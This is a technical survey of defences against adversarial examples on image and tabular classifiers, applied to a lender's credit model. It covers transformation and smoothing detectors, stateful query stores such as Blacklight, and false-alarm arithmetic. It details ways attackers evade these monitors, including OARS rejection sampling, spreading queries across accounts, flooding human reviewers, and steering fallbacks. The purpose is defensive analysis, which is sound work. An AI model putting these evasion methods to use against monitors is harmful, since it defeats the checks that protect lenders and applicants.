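### Flips, zooms and small shifts

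Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, replaced noise with changes that happen naturally in photography, such as flipping an image left to right or zooming in slightly. A photograph of a dog should still look like a dog after a flip. They also used a slight blur, but only in a separate detector for the network's ordinary mistakes. The alarm score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class probabilities before and after the change $t$:

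$$s(x) = \sum_c f_c(x)\,\ln\frac{f_c(x)}{f_c(t(x))}$$

With attackers who didn't know about the detector, a flip gave an AUC of about 0.94 to 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on ImageNet.

The detector is reportedly hard to defeat even for an attacker who knows everything about it. The test treated the classifier and detector as one system with an extra "adversarial" class, and used Carlini and Wagner's attack to make that system assign images to a chosen wrong class. The detection threshold allowed 1% false alarms. Distortion, the average change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 255, was 0.75 for an attack that ignored the detector.

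| Change | Evaded, standard setting | Distortion | Evaded, low temperature | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 100% | 1.64 | 53% | 7.54 |
| Zoom | 97% | 1.71 | 55% | 6.84 |
| Half-pixel shift | 93% | 1.20 | 84% | 4.17 |

At the standard temperature, the detector failed almost completely, and the changes remained invisible. The claim of robustness therefore depends on the low temperature, a number that divides the logits before the network converts them into probabilities. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the leading class gets 88% at a temperature of 1 and more than 99.9999% at 0.12. At low temperatures, the alarm score stays near zero when the same class clearly leads for both versions of the image, and rises steeply when the leading classes differ.

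Gradient searches work poorly on a score that is nearly flat in some places and very steep in others, which may explain much of the improvement. Carlini and Wagner's attack has no fixed limit on distortion, and Bahat and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could always replace the picture with a genuine one from another class. A working search should therefore always succeed, if only by making a large change. With a flip, the attack failed on nearly half the images, so it was getting stuck, and the distortion figures for its successes probably overstate how much distortion an attacker needs.

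A better test would use an attack that makes the logits of both the image and its flipped version match those of another class. This is easier than attacking a noise test because a flip has no randomness to average over. Orthogonal projected gradient descent would also be reasonable. The evaluation also found that an attacker who accepts any wrong class needed a distortion of only 1.4, even against the stronger detector. The detector's developers considered this less interesting because ImageNet has many similar classes, such as breeds of dog. But a lender has only two decisions, so any wrong decision is the one the attacker wants.

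### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also adds noise to each input, but the defender classifies many noisy copies and returns the most common answer. This hardens the model instead of monitoring for attacks, and it comes with a mathematical guarantee of robustness.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ for each pixel value, and a share $p$ of the noisy copies get the winning class. Then no change with a Euclidean size below

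$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share $p$ of the distribution below it. With $\sigma$ at 0.25, a winning share of 90% guarantees a radius of 0.32, and one of 99% guarantees 0.58.

The proof works because an attacker who moves the input by a distance $r$ also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds largely overlap. In the worst case, the decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the move, and the winning share falls from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$. This stays above one half as long as $r$ is less than $R$. The proof holds for any classifier and any attack within that distance.

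The guarantee reduces accuracy because the classifier has to work on noisy images. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) correctly classified 67% of unaltered ImageNet pictures with $\sigma$ at 0.25, compared with about 76% for an ordinary network of the same design. For 49% of pictures, the answer was correct and guaranteed within a radius of 0.5. Doubling the noise gave correct answers guaranteed within a radius of 1 for 37% of pictures, but accuracy on unaltered ones fell to 57%. Each guarantee required 100,000 noisy copies. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) raised the 49% figure for radius 0.5 to 71% by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification.

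A radius of 0.5 is small. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a colour image 224 pixels square, changes each pixel value by 0.0013, a third of the smallest step an 8-bit file can record. Goodfellow and colleagues' change of 0.007 per pixel value has a Euclidean size of about 2.7 on the same image, well outside the guaranteed radius.

The guaranteed radius is also a poor alarm score, because adversarial images don't always have smaller radii than genuine ones. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which makes changes that are larger than the guarantee covers but hard for people to notice, and gives the altered image a misleading certificate of its own. That certificate is mathematically valid for the image the attacker submitted, but it doesn't show whether the image is genuine.

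### Perturbing a loan application

Random noise suits pixels because a slightly noisy photograph still shows the same thing, but it doesn't suit most entries on a form. No value is slightly different from "car purchase", and a postcode one digit away may be in another city. Noise would also break integrity constraints, for example by turning a 36-month term into 37.4 months.

The lender's models also limit what a noise test can detect. In a logistic regression with weights $w$, noise $\eta$ changes the log-odds by $w \cdot \eta$ regardless of the application, so the changes have the same distribution for every applicant and the test provides no information. Boosted trees do react differently to different applications, but only when the noise moves an input value across a cut-off. Noise tests on probabilities can also fail when there are only two classes. Bhusal and colleagues found that noise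 barely changed the probabilities from a network-traffic classifier, so they couldn't use Yu and colleagues' noise test.

PASA, which uses logits, reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 on the same traffic data. This result is encouraging for tabular data, but the attacks could change the recorded features in ways that real traffic might not allow, and they weren't designed to evade the detector.

A lender could use plausible edits instead of noise. For example, it could lower the reported income by 200, shorten the time in the current job by a month, recalculate any totals and score the application again. This would flag the dishonest applicant who reports 40,100, but also every honest applicant who earns between 40,000 and 40,200. The dishonest applicant could avoid the flag by claiming 41,000. Larger edits would catch that lie too, but would cause more false alarms.

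Randomised smoothing can also be adapted to forms by hiding fields at random instead of adding noise. Suppose a model makes each decision from five randomly chosen fields out of 28, and the lender takes a vote over every possible set of five fields. An applicant who changes two fields affects 33% of the votes, so a decision with more than 83% of the vote is safe whatever those two fields contain. An applicant who can change five fields affects 66% of the votes, which is enough to overturn even a unanimous decision.

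Large lies and copied profiles are even harder to detect with a perturbation test. If someone who earns 24,000 claims to earn 60,000, lowering the claim to 58,000 will probably not change the decision, so the false application is as stable as an honest one.

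## Detecting an attacker's repeated queries

An attacker without a copy of the model has to learn about it by submitting inputs and watching the results. A broker probing the lender's model might submit applications with incomes of 39,500, 39,700, 39,900 and 40,100 in turn. Each application looks ordinary alone, but honest applicants rarely produce such a series. Stateful detection stores past queries and compares each new one with them to look for these series.

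In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner explain that an attacker's queries to an image classifier lie close together because the attack changes the image in small steps, and because the attacker has to try many random variations of the current image to choose each step.

An earlier detector stored each account's queries separately and banned an account if its queries were too similar. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker could open a new account after each ban. In one such attack, the model answered 322 of 328 queries. The paper's own detector, also called Blacklight, therefore stores all accounts' queries together and rejects individual queries instead of banning accounts.

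### How Blacklight compares queries

Comparing each new image with a million stored ones pixel by pixel would take far too long, so Blacklight stores a short fingerprint of each image:

1. It sorts each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, into bands 50 wide. Values of 112 and 118 fall into the same band, so most small changes disappear. Blacklight first shifts each value by a secret random amount, which hides where the bands begin.
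2. It lays the results out in a row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values. A small CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, which give 3,053 overlapping runs.
3. It converts each run into a hash, a number that is the same for identical runs but completely different if even one value differs.
4. It keeps the 50 largest hashes as the fingerprint. Two nearly identical images share most of their hashes, so they usually keep the same ones.
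5. It rejects the image if more than 25 of its hashes match those of any earlier image.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against eight attacks on four image datasets. It detected every attack, usually within eight queries, and no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Without Blacklight, the same attacks succeeded 89% to 100% of the time on CIFAR-10.

The false alarm rate was 0.37% on a million ordinary photographs and 1.74% on video frames. Before the video test, the researchers removed 33,227 exact duplicates from 587,137 frames. Each duplicate would have matched another frame, so leaving them in would have raised the rate to about 7%. An organisation whose customers often resend the same file should expect a rate closer to 7%.

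### Counting similar loan applications

In the O'Reilly article, Hall suggests counting how many similar records the model has recently scored and giving the model that count as an extra input. The count is useless when the lender first trains the model, because there are no live queries yet. At first, the lender can send any application with a count above zero to a person. Later, the lender can retrain the model so that a high count weighs against an application.

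Retraining the model to use the count of similar applications is risky because it would also penalise honest people who correct a mistake and apply again. Someone could also get a rival refused by submitting several applications similar to the rival's. Using the count to flag applications for human review seems better.

Chance matches are also a bigger problem for forms than for photographs. Suppose the store holds $N$ honest applications, and two unrelated applications count as similar with probability $p$. If matches are independent, the false alarm rate is

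$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If $p$ is 1 in 100,000, the rate is 1% for a store of 1,000 applications and 9.5% for a store of 10,000. Chance matches are more likely between applications than between photographs, because two people can easily give similar answers to 28 questions, while two unrelated photographs almost never agree on thousands of pixel values.

The closest evidence comes from malware detection, where classifiers often represent a program as a list of yes-or-no features. Rashid and Such (2023) found in *MalProtect* that detectors that only measure how similar or unusual queries are were much less effective there than on images. Their detector also uses the features that recent queries share and how well an autoencoder can reconstruct the queries, and a trained model combines the evidence. It reduced the success rate of query attacks by more than 80%. They report that an attacker who knew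 everything about the detector still had little success, but they designed that attack themselves.

### Staying below the similarity threshold

When a detector rejects a query, the attacker learns that it was too similar to an earlier one. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses this information, Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS). The attacker first learns from rejections how different the queries need to be, then makes later ones just different enough to pass. The attacker doesn't need to know which detector is in use.

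Feng and colleagues added OARS to six existing attacks and ran them against Blacklight. Without OARS, all six had failed every time. The table shows the success rates with OARS and, in brackets, the average number of queries per success. An attack counted as successful only if the final image stayed within a budget of 0.05, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
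|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Probabilities | 99% (1,540) | 100% (10,551) |
| Square | Probabilities | 93% (218) | 84% (173) |
| HopSkipJump | Label only | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) |
| QEBA | Label only | 98% (1,294) | 50% (37,924) |
| SurFree | Label only | 81% (145) | 93% (1,006) |
| Boundary | Label only | 98% (3,302) | 38% (4,262) |

Blacklight added between less than $1 and about $18 to the cost of a successful attack, at typical prices for online image classifiers. A stricter similarity threshold raised the false alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. With a second detector running alongside Blacklight, the Square attack still succeeded 95% of the time. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that a newer attack can also evade Blacklight by randomising its queries.

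These attacks exploit Blacklight's reliance on comparing queries in pairs. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead links each query to the most similar earlier ones and examines the resulting network. An attack's queries tend to form a tree, with many variations of one image, then a move to a new image and many variations of that. In the paper's tests, OARS succeeded 78% of the time against Blacklight but only 4% against the paper's detector.

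### Using the order of the model's outputs

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, also examine whole series of queries, but they add the model's soft labels, which are the probabilities it gives to each class. During an attack, the probability of the original class tends to drift as the attacker builds on earlier results. A series of similar but harmless images should not show this drift.

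Their detector works in two phases. The first groups similar queries with a method like Blacklight's, but with bands 80 wide, so it treats more queries as similar. It also rounds some values up at random to make the threshold harder to work out. Once a group contains at least 15 queries, the second phase tracks the probability of the first query's predicted class across the group. The defender can track this probability even if customers see only labels.

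The second phase uses the Ljung–Box test, a standard check for whether values in a series depend on earlier ones. If $\rho_k$ is the correlation between values $k$ places apart in a series of $n$, the test statistic is

$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\rho_k^2}{n-k}$$

where $h$ is the largest gap considered. For 15 queries and $h = 1$, a correlation of 0.6 gives a $Q$ of 6.6, which a series without any pattern would exceed only about 1% of the time. A correlation of 0.3 gives 1.6, which such a series would exceed about 20% of the time. The detector raises an alarm when this probability is below 2.5%, so it would flag only the first series.

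Lee and colleagues tested 100 series of each of four kinds, with 50 queries per series. The table shows how many each detector flagged.

| Series | Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | Blacklight, ImageNet | New detector, either dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Unrelated photographs | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| One photograph with different random noise | 97 | 76 | 0 |
| Successive frames from a camera | 100 | 96 | 0 |

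This is a large improvement for services that receive many similar images. When the researchers mixed attacks with thousands of ordinary images from ImageNet and camera feeds, 6% of the queries that the new detector flagged were harmless, compared with 42% for Blacklight. But the second phase can only cancel alarms from the first. If an attack's queries don't look similar, the first phase raises no alarm for the second to check, so resistance to OARS depends entirely on the first phase.

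### Whether OARS needs too much noise

Lee and colleagues argue that an attacker can evade the first phase only by adding so much noise that doing so defeats the purpose of the attack. They tested the first phase alone against OARS versions of the HopSkipJump and Boundary attacks, using 20 images from each dataset. Neither attack succeeded within 50,000 queries.

The argument doesn't distinguish clearly between noise in the exploratory queries and noise in the final image. The attacker adds noise to the exploratory queries to make them differ from one another, and it doesn't matter if they look strange, because often nobody looks at them. Only the final image has to stay close to the original, as it did in Feng and colleagues' successful attacks.

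If Lee and colleagues measured noise on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the exploratory noise needed against their detector typically changed each pixel value by 3% to 4% of its range. That is about twice as much as against Blacklight, but still below the 5% budget for the final image.

A stronger version of the argument is that queries so far apart give the attacker too little information about which way to move. This happened when Li and colleagues tested attackers who knew Blacklight's settings and changed at least one value in every run of pixels. Their queries avoided detection, but the attacks wandered without making progress.

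It is harder to tell whether this also happens to OARS against the new detector. On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues' OARS attacks also failed every time against Blacklight, although Feng and colleagues had success rates of 82% and 98% with the same two attacks. Lee and colleagues may have tuned the attacks badly, so the failures against the new detector are weak evidence.

The ImageNet result is more informative, because the two attacks succeeded 35% and 55% of the time against Blacklight and never against the new detector. But the test used only 20 images, and no successes in 20 is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%. The 50,000-query limit also left little room for a slower attack, since these attacks needed 20,000 to 35,000 queries without any defence.

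The first phase probably makes OARS harder, but the test doesn't show that evasion requires excessive noise. The 4% success rate in *Query Provenance Analysis* is better evidence for examining whole series of queries, because OARS worked well against the older detectors in that paper. Mixing in unrelated queries doesn't hide an attack from Lee and colleagues' detector, because its first phase picks out the similar ones. Changing the order of the similar queries might hide the drift in the soft labels, but Lee and colleagues kept each attack's queries in their original order.

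### What a query store misses

An attacker who develops an adversarial example on a surrogate model may need to submit only the finished input, so the store has no earlier query to match it with. Li and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest combining Blacklight with adversarial training. When attackers started with a surrogate but refined the result through queries, Blacklight caught them, typically on the second query.

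Spreading queries over many accounts defeats a detector that stores each account's queries separately. Feng and colleagues needed an average of only 2 to 21 accounts per attack against the 2019 design. Storing all accounts' queries together removes this weakness, but only within one organisation. A broker could probe several lenders that use similar models, sending each too few applications to stand out.

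An attacker can also try to avoid detection by waiting for the stored queries to be cleared. Li and colleagues suggest clearing Blacklight's store about once a day to save space. They calculated that even the fastest attack would take about three years if the attacker stopped at each rejection and resumed after the next reset. A lender receives far fewer queries than an image service, so it could keep its records for much longer, though this would produce more chance matches.

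Query limits work without measuring similarity. Hall recommends restricting rapid predictions for any one user, and Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, points out that many legitimate users need only a few predictions. Suppose an attack on the lender took 145 queries, the lowest average for CIFAR-10 in the OARS table. If the lender accepted three applications a year from each verified person, the attacker would need 49 identities to finish within a year. The limit is much weaker if anyone can open an account with a new email address.

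The consequences of a failed attempt also matter. In Goodfellow's example, someone who tries to fool face recognition at a guarded entrance may be arrested after one failure, while someone with anonymous accounts can keep uploading fake images until one passes.

### Repeating one successful input

An attacker may need to find only one mistake. Goodfellow describes an attacker who submits ordinary, unrelated inputs until the model gets one wrong, then submits that input again and again. If the model's normal error rate is $r$, finding the first mistake takes $1/r$ attempts on average. Over $m$ attempts, the error rate is therefore about

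$$\frac{m - 1/r}{m}$$

A model that is wrong 2% of the time makes its first mistake after about 50 inputs. If an attacker then keeps resubmitting the input it got wrong, the model's error rate over 10,000 inputs is about 99.5%. Making the model more accurate hardly helps, because keeping the error rate to 5% during this attack would require a normal error rate of about 1 in 10,000.

A similarity store won't detect an attacker's search for mistakes, because the inputs are unrelated, but it will detect the first exact repeat. Goodfellow proposes a simple version that refuses any input the model has already seen, which brings the error rate back to 2% or less. But legitimate users also submit repeats, as when two people receive the same email and both check whether it is spam. Attackers can also vary an input slightly, so the store has to detect near matches. An attacker with a copy of the model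 can collect thousands of different inputs that cause mistakes offline and use each one once, leaving no repeats to detect.

An attacker targeting the lender would probably resubmit one successful application under 200 names. The lender could catch the second application by comparing it with stored applications on the fields that affect the estimated risk, ignoring names and addresses. If the comparison included fields with little effect on the estimate, such as the number of pets, the attacker could change them to disguise each copy with little effect on its chance of approval. The first application would still get through, but the lender could use a later match to identify which loan to re-examine.

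## False alarms, combined monitors and what follows an alarm

A monitor that catches most attacks can still be of little use to the lender if nearly all its alarms are false. The share of alarms that are false depends on how rare attacks are, which researchers seldom consider when they test a detector.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose the lender receives 200,000 applications a year, and 40 of them are adversarial examples that fool the complex model. A monitor with a 90% detection rate flags 36 of the 40. If its false alarm rate is 1%, it also flags about 2,000 of the 199,960 honest applications. Only 36 of the roughly 2,036 alarms, or 1.8%, are genuine.

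This share is the monitor's precision. If attacks make up a share $\pi$ of all applications, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Assuming a 90% detection rate is optimistic when the attacker is adaptive. In the worst case that Feldsar and colleagues reported, detection fell to 17%. At that rate, the lender would get about 7 genuine alarms a year, or 0.3% of all alarms. Researchers also tend to allow false alarm rates above 1%. Feldsar and colleagues note that 5% is a common choice, and *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022) uses 10% but calls for a stricter standard.

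| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Genuine alarms | False alarms | Precision | Alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 36 | 2,000 | 1.8% | 57 |
| 17% | 1% | 7 | 2,000 | 0.3% | 295 |
| 90% | 5% | 36 | 10,000 | 0.4% | 279 |
| 17% | 5% | 7 | 10,000 | 0.07% | 1,471 |

A monitor with low precision can still be worth using. If an underwriter spends 15 minutes on each alarm, 57 alarms take about 14 hours, and paying for that time may be cheap compared with the loss on a large loan. At the rates in the bottom row, underwriters would spend about 368 hours for each attack caught. Staff may also lose patience. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026), which describes a monitor for industrial sensor data, notes that operators switch this kind of monitoring off because of nuisance alarms.

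Better detection barely raises precision. A monitor that caught all 40 attacks at a 1% false alarm rate would have a precision of 2.0%. For half the alarms to be genuine at 90% detection, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.018%, or one honest application in 5,600. The lender would struggle to set a threshold that strict, because fewer than two of 10,000 past applications should exceed it.

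### What the area under the curve hides

Many papers summarise a detector by its AUC, which equals the detection rate averaged over every possible false alarm rate from 0 to 100%. The lender can use only false alarm rates below about 1%, which make up a hundredth of that average. A detector that caught nothing at false alarm rates up to 5% and everything at higher rates would have an AUC of 95%.

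The network that Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained to check a classifier's predictions had an AUC of 79% on CIFAR-10 under adaptive attack, and it caught 21.5% of the attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. On photographs of house numbers, with attacks that limited the overall size of the change, the AUC was 71.5%, but the network caught only 2.4% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate, so an attacked image was about half as likely to raise an alarm as an ordinary one.

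Detectors for AI-written text have the same problem. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a detector with an AUC of 0.89 that caught less than 20% of AI-written text at a 1% false alarm rate, and argues that papers should report detection at a fixed false alarm rate. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) had already noted that AUC is not ideal when the numbers of attacked and clean inputs are very unequal.

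A detector with a low detection rate can still be useful if it raises few false alarms. In *REALIS* (2026), a test of detectors for AI-generated images, one detector had an AUC of 0.81 and caught only 12% of the generated images, but it flagged fewer than 0.05% of real ones. At those rates, the lender would get about 5 genuine alarms and at most 100 false ones, a precision of almost 5% at worst. That is better than the 1.8% in the opening example, although the lender would miss 35 of the 40 attacks.

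Precision figures in papers need similar care, because they depend on the share of attacked inputs in the test set. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* used equal numbers of clean and attacked images. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and flags 2% of clean inputs would have a precision of 98% on such a test set, but only 0.9% at the lender.

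### Why false alarms increase over time

The lender sets its threshold on past applications, so the false alarm rate holds only while new applications resemble them. Even on similar data, the rate normally differs a little from the one chosen. Bhusal and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that a detector's false alarm rate on new images will match the rate chosen in advance. In Feldsar and colleagues' work, one monitor flagged 7.3% of ordinary photographs instead of the intended 5%. For the lender, that difference would mean almost 4,600 extra false alarms a year.

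A change in the mix of applicants can raise the false alarm rate well above the level a lender planned for. Suppose the alarm scores of honest applicants follow a bell curve, and the lender sets the threshold so that 1% of them exceed it. If an advertising campaign then attracts younger applicants and the average score rises by half a standard deviation, the false alarm rate rises to 3.4%. With a rise of a full standard deviation, it reaches 9.2%.

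In the sparse autoencoder study, a simpler comparison detector had near-perfect precision on familiar images, but averaged only about 70% on images from a different dataset. Half the test images were attacks, so if the detector still caught 90% of them, it must have flagged roughly 39% of the clean images, compared with a target of 2%.

A monitor can also raise its own false alarm rate. ConfGuard compares each new estimate of a machine's remaining life with estimates it recently accepted. After a wrong rejection, the comparison data stay out of date, so more wrong rejections may follow. When Arunkumar and colleagues set the threshold as if each reading were separate, aiming for 5% false alarms, the running monitor flagged 14% of normal readings on one dataset. A lender that updates its reference data only with unflagged applications risks the same problem, because flagged applications from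 a new kind of honest customer never enter the data.

To fix this, they run the whole monitor on complete histories of healthy machines and choose the threshold from the results. If future machines behave like past ones, this guarantees an average false alarm rate of at most 5% with at least 19 histories, or at most 1% with at least 99. In their tests the rate was 2.7%.

The lender could instead reset its threshold every month using recent applications, but some of those may come from an attacker. With about 16,700 applications a month, a 1% false alarm rate means about 167 alarms. An attacker who submitted 167 very odd applications would push the new threshold above almost every honest applicant's score, and could then begin the real attack.

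### Running several monitors at once

Combining monitors might improve these numbers. Suppose the lender has two monitors that make mistakes independently, each with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate.

| Rule | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Genuine alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if either raises an alarm | 99% | 1.99% | 40 | 3,979 | 1.0% |
| Flag only if both do | 81% | 0.01% | 32 | 20 | 62% |

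Requiring both alarms would nearly solve the base-rate problem if honest applicants triggered the two monitors independently, but they don't. An autoencoder may flag a self-employed applicant with an irregular income as unusual, and two models may also disagree about that applicant. If 30% of the honest applications that set off one monitor also set off the other, the lender gets 600 false alarms instead of 20, and precision drops to 5%.

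An adaptive attacker removes the rest of the benefit. When the lender requires both alarms, the attacker has to evade only the easier monitor. When either alarm is enough, the attacker has to evade both, but the 99% figure applies only to attacks made without regard to the monitors. An attacker who searches for an input that passes both needs just one to exist within the budget. The search is no different in kind from an attack on a single monitor, because the attacker can merge the alarm scores $s_j$ and thresholds $\tau_j$ into one score:

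$$S(x) = \max_j \bigl(s_j(x) - \tau_j\bigr)$$

No monitor raises an alarm as long as $S(x)$ is zero or less.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, used this construction against three detectors at once. Two were neural networks trained to recognise attacks, one from the image and one from the classifier's inner layers. The third was a kernel density detector. Carlini and Wagner had already broken each of them separately. On CIFAR-10, the average distortion needed to fool the classifier was 0.11 without detectors and 0.18 with all three, and the changes remained invisible.

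This is partly because an attack designed to evade one detector can also evade another. Attacks designed to evade only the inner-layer network also evaded the density detector 92% of the time and the image network 51% of the time. Attacks designed for the density detector transferred much less often, evading the two networks 18% and 21% of the time.

He and colleagues also attacked defences whose parts were meant to complement each other. One defence combined a general digit classifier with specialists for classes that attacks often confuse. The researchers found altered digits that the general classifier and every relevant specialist assigned to the same wrong class, though this took 81% more distortion than fooling a single classifier. On photographs, fooling the combined feature-squeezing detector took less distortion (0.60) than fooling colour rounding alone (0.95). An altered image that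 passes the combined test will nearly always fool the classifier after rounding too, so the lower figure probably reflects a better search for such images, not a weaker defence.

These experiments used small networks and at most 100 images per dataset, but they did find that combining detectors forces the attacker to make larger changes to the input. A 60% larger change makes no visible difference to a photograph, but on a loan form it could turn a lie that an underwriter overlooks into one they question.

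Newer work mostly agrees with He and colleagues or doesn't test their finding. *CARE* (2024) found that simple ensembles of classifiers on security data did not resist adaptive attackers. *RAID* (2025) attacked seven detectors of AI-generated images and tried each attack on the other six. Whether an attack worked on another detector depended largely on whether the two had similar architectures, and attacks transferred between CLIP-based detectors at least 77.6% of the time. This suggests choosing monitors that work in very different ways, such as an integrity constraint and a query store.

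Feldsar and colleagues objected that He and colleagues had given the attacker full access to the detectors. They combined two of their alarm rules, prediction deviation and confidence drop. On photographs, the combination caught 98% of ordinary attacks, compared with 76% and 82% for the separate rules. But they ran their adaptive attack only against the separate rules, so they didn't test whether the combination would withstand an attack designed to evade it.

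*Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida, 2024) considers a defender who has several detectors and doesn't know which attack to expect. Its rule chooses the combined probability that minimizes the largest mismatch with any one detector. If three detectors put the probability of an attack at 95%, 10% and 10%, a plain average gives 38%, while this rule gives 54%, so one confident detector can still raise the alarm. The attacks in the paper's tests target the classifier and aren't designed to evade the detectors, so the rule helps more against an unfamiliar attack than against an attacker who knows about the detectors.

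Even a nearly perfect combination fails if the attacker has a copy of it. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2024) gives the example of a fixed detector that catches 99.9% of attacks. The attacker generates a few thousand adversarial inputs offline, keeps the handful that pass, and submits only those. The paper proposes drawing a detector at random from a large family for each input, so the attacker can't know in advance which one will be used. An input that evades 30% of the family would get through 30% of the time. How much that deters an attacker depends on what happens after a failed attempt.

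### What an attacker gains from each response

After an alarm, the lender can refuse the application, use the benchmark model's estimate or ask an underwriter to decide, but an attacker can exploit any of these responses.

Refusing flagged applicants takes the least work, but with a 1% false alarm rate it turns away about 56 honest applicants for each attack it stops. It pays only if a successful attack costs the lender more than the profit on 56 ordinary loans. Feldsar and colleagues suggest that letting an attacker in usually does more harm than inconveniencing a legitimate user, but they are comparing one attacker with one legitimate user.

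A visible refusal also helps the attacker locate the threshold. Suppose a claimed income of 40,000 passes the monitor and one of 60,000 sets it off. The attacker can try 50,000 and keep halving the remaining range, which locates the threshold to within about 160 after seven applications. The lender can use the same wording for every refusal, so that a rejected applicant can't tell an alarm from a poor credit score. But an attacker with a good surrogate of the complex model can still guess that the monitor caused a refusal when the surrogate predicted approval.

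Falling back on the benchmark model after an alarm lets an attacker choose which model makes the decision. Ignoring cases where the benchmark gives the lower risk estimate prevents this only if the alarm comes from comparing the two models. If an anomaly detector also triggers the fallback, an applicant whom only the benchmark would approve can get the loan by entering something strange on the form, such as 14 dependants, which is much easier than avoiding an alarm. The lender can prevent this by using the higher of the two estimates after any alarm, but honest applicants who set off the monitor then face a stricter test than everyone else.

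Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, measured how much damage such steering can do. In their systems, an allocator sends each case to a main model or to one of several experts. They altered images so that the allocator chose an expert reliable on only a few categories. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, fell from 72.8% to 13.4%, even though the attack left the experts' answers unchanged. On house-price data, the same kind of attack raised the typical error from 0.17 to 0.41. An allocator trained to resist these attacks kept accuracy at 64.8% on altered images, but lowered it to 67.0% on unaltered ones.

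Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, attacked systems that use a model's prediction only when a verifier can prove that no small change to the input would alter it, and otherwise use a fallback. They poisoned 1% of the training data to plant a trigger that reduced the share of provable predictions by up to 95 percentage points. The attacker can then send most cases to the fallback without making the model wrong about any of them. This leads to worse decisions or, if the fallback is a careful one, delays. The attack requires access to the training data, but an applicant can set off the lender's anomaly detector just by submitting an unusual form.

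Human review avoids handing the decision to a weaker model, but reviewers have limited time. The opening example produces about eight alarms per working day. If the underwriters can review 20 a day, an attacker can submit 200 strange applications along with the one they want approved. The chance that an underwriter reviews that application the same day is about 10%. If the lender lets the complex model decide the rest, the attack will probably succeed. If it holds every flagged application for review, honest applicants wait up to ten days. Raising the alarm threshold would shorten the queue but weaken the monitor. Arunkumar and colleagues treat forced escalation as an attacker's goal in its own right, because it stops the automated system from doing useful work even if the attacker can't change any decision.

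An attacker may also want a particular person to review a case. Montreuil and colleagues describe an accomplice who is paid per case and so profits from a higher caseload. A corrupt underwriter could do more harm by approving flagged applications, so the lender should assign them to reviewers at random.

Review also works only if the reviewer has better information than the models. A person can still recognize the dog in an altered photograph, but an underwriter who reads a false income on a well-prepared form will probably approve the application because it looks ordinary. The most useful response to an alarm is therefore to ask for evidence that the applicant can't easily fake, such as payroll records obtained directly from the employer, and to leave the application undecided until it arrives. An attacker then learns little about the threshold and can't choose which model decides the application.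 If they send a flood of strange applications, the extra work falls mostly on them.

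## Whether detecting attacks is easier than resisting them

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that flagging an altered input and classifying it correctly are almost equally hard for a defender with unlimited computing time. Monitoring is attractive partly because flagging sounds easier.

### Turning a detector into a hardened classifier

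Tramèr treats the model and its monitor as a single system, a detector, which either labels an input or rejects it. The detector is robust for an ordinary input $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts $x$ and labels it correctly.
- It either rejects or correctly labels every altered version of $x$ within distance $\epsilon$.

The theorem starts from a detector that is robust at distance $\epsilon$ for some share of ordinary inputs, say 80%. From it, one can build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ for at least 80% of inputs. Given a submitted input $\hat{x}$, the classifier works as follows:

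1. It runs the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts, the classifier outputs the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for some $x'$ that the detector accepts, and outputs the label of $x'$.
3. If there is no such input, it guesses.

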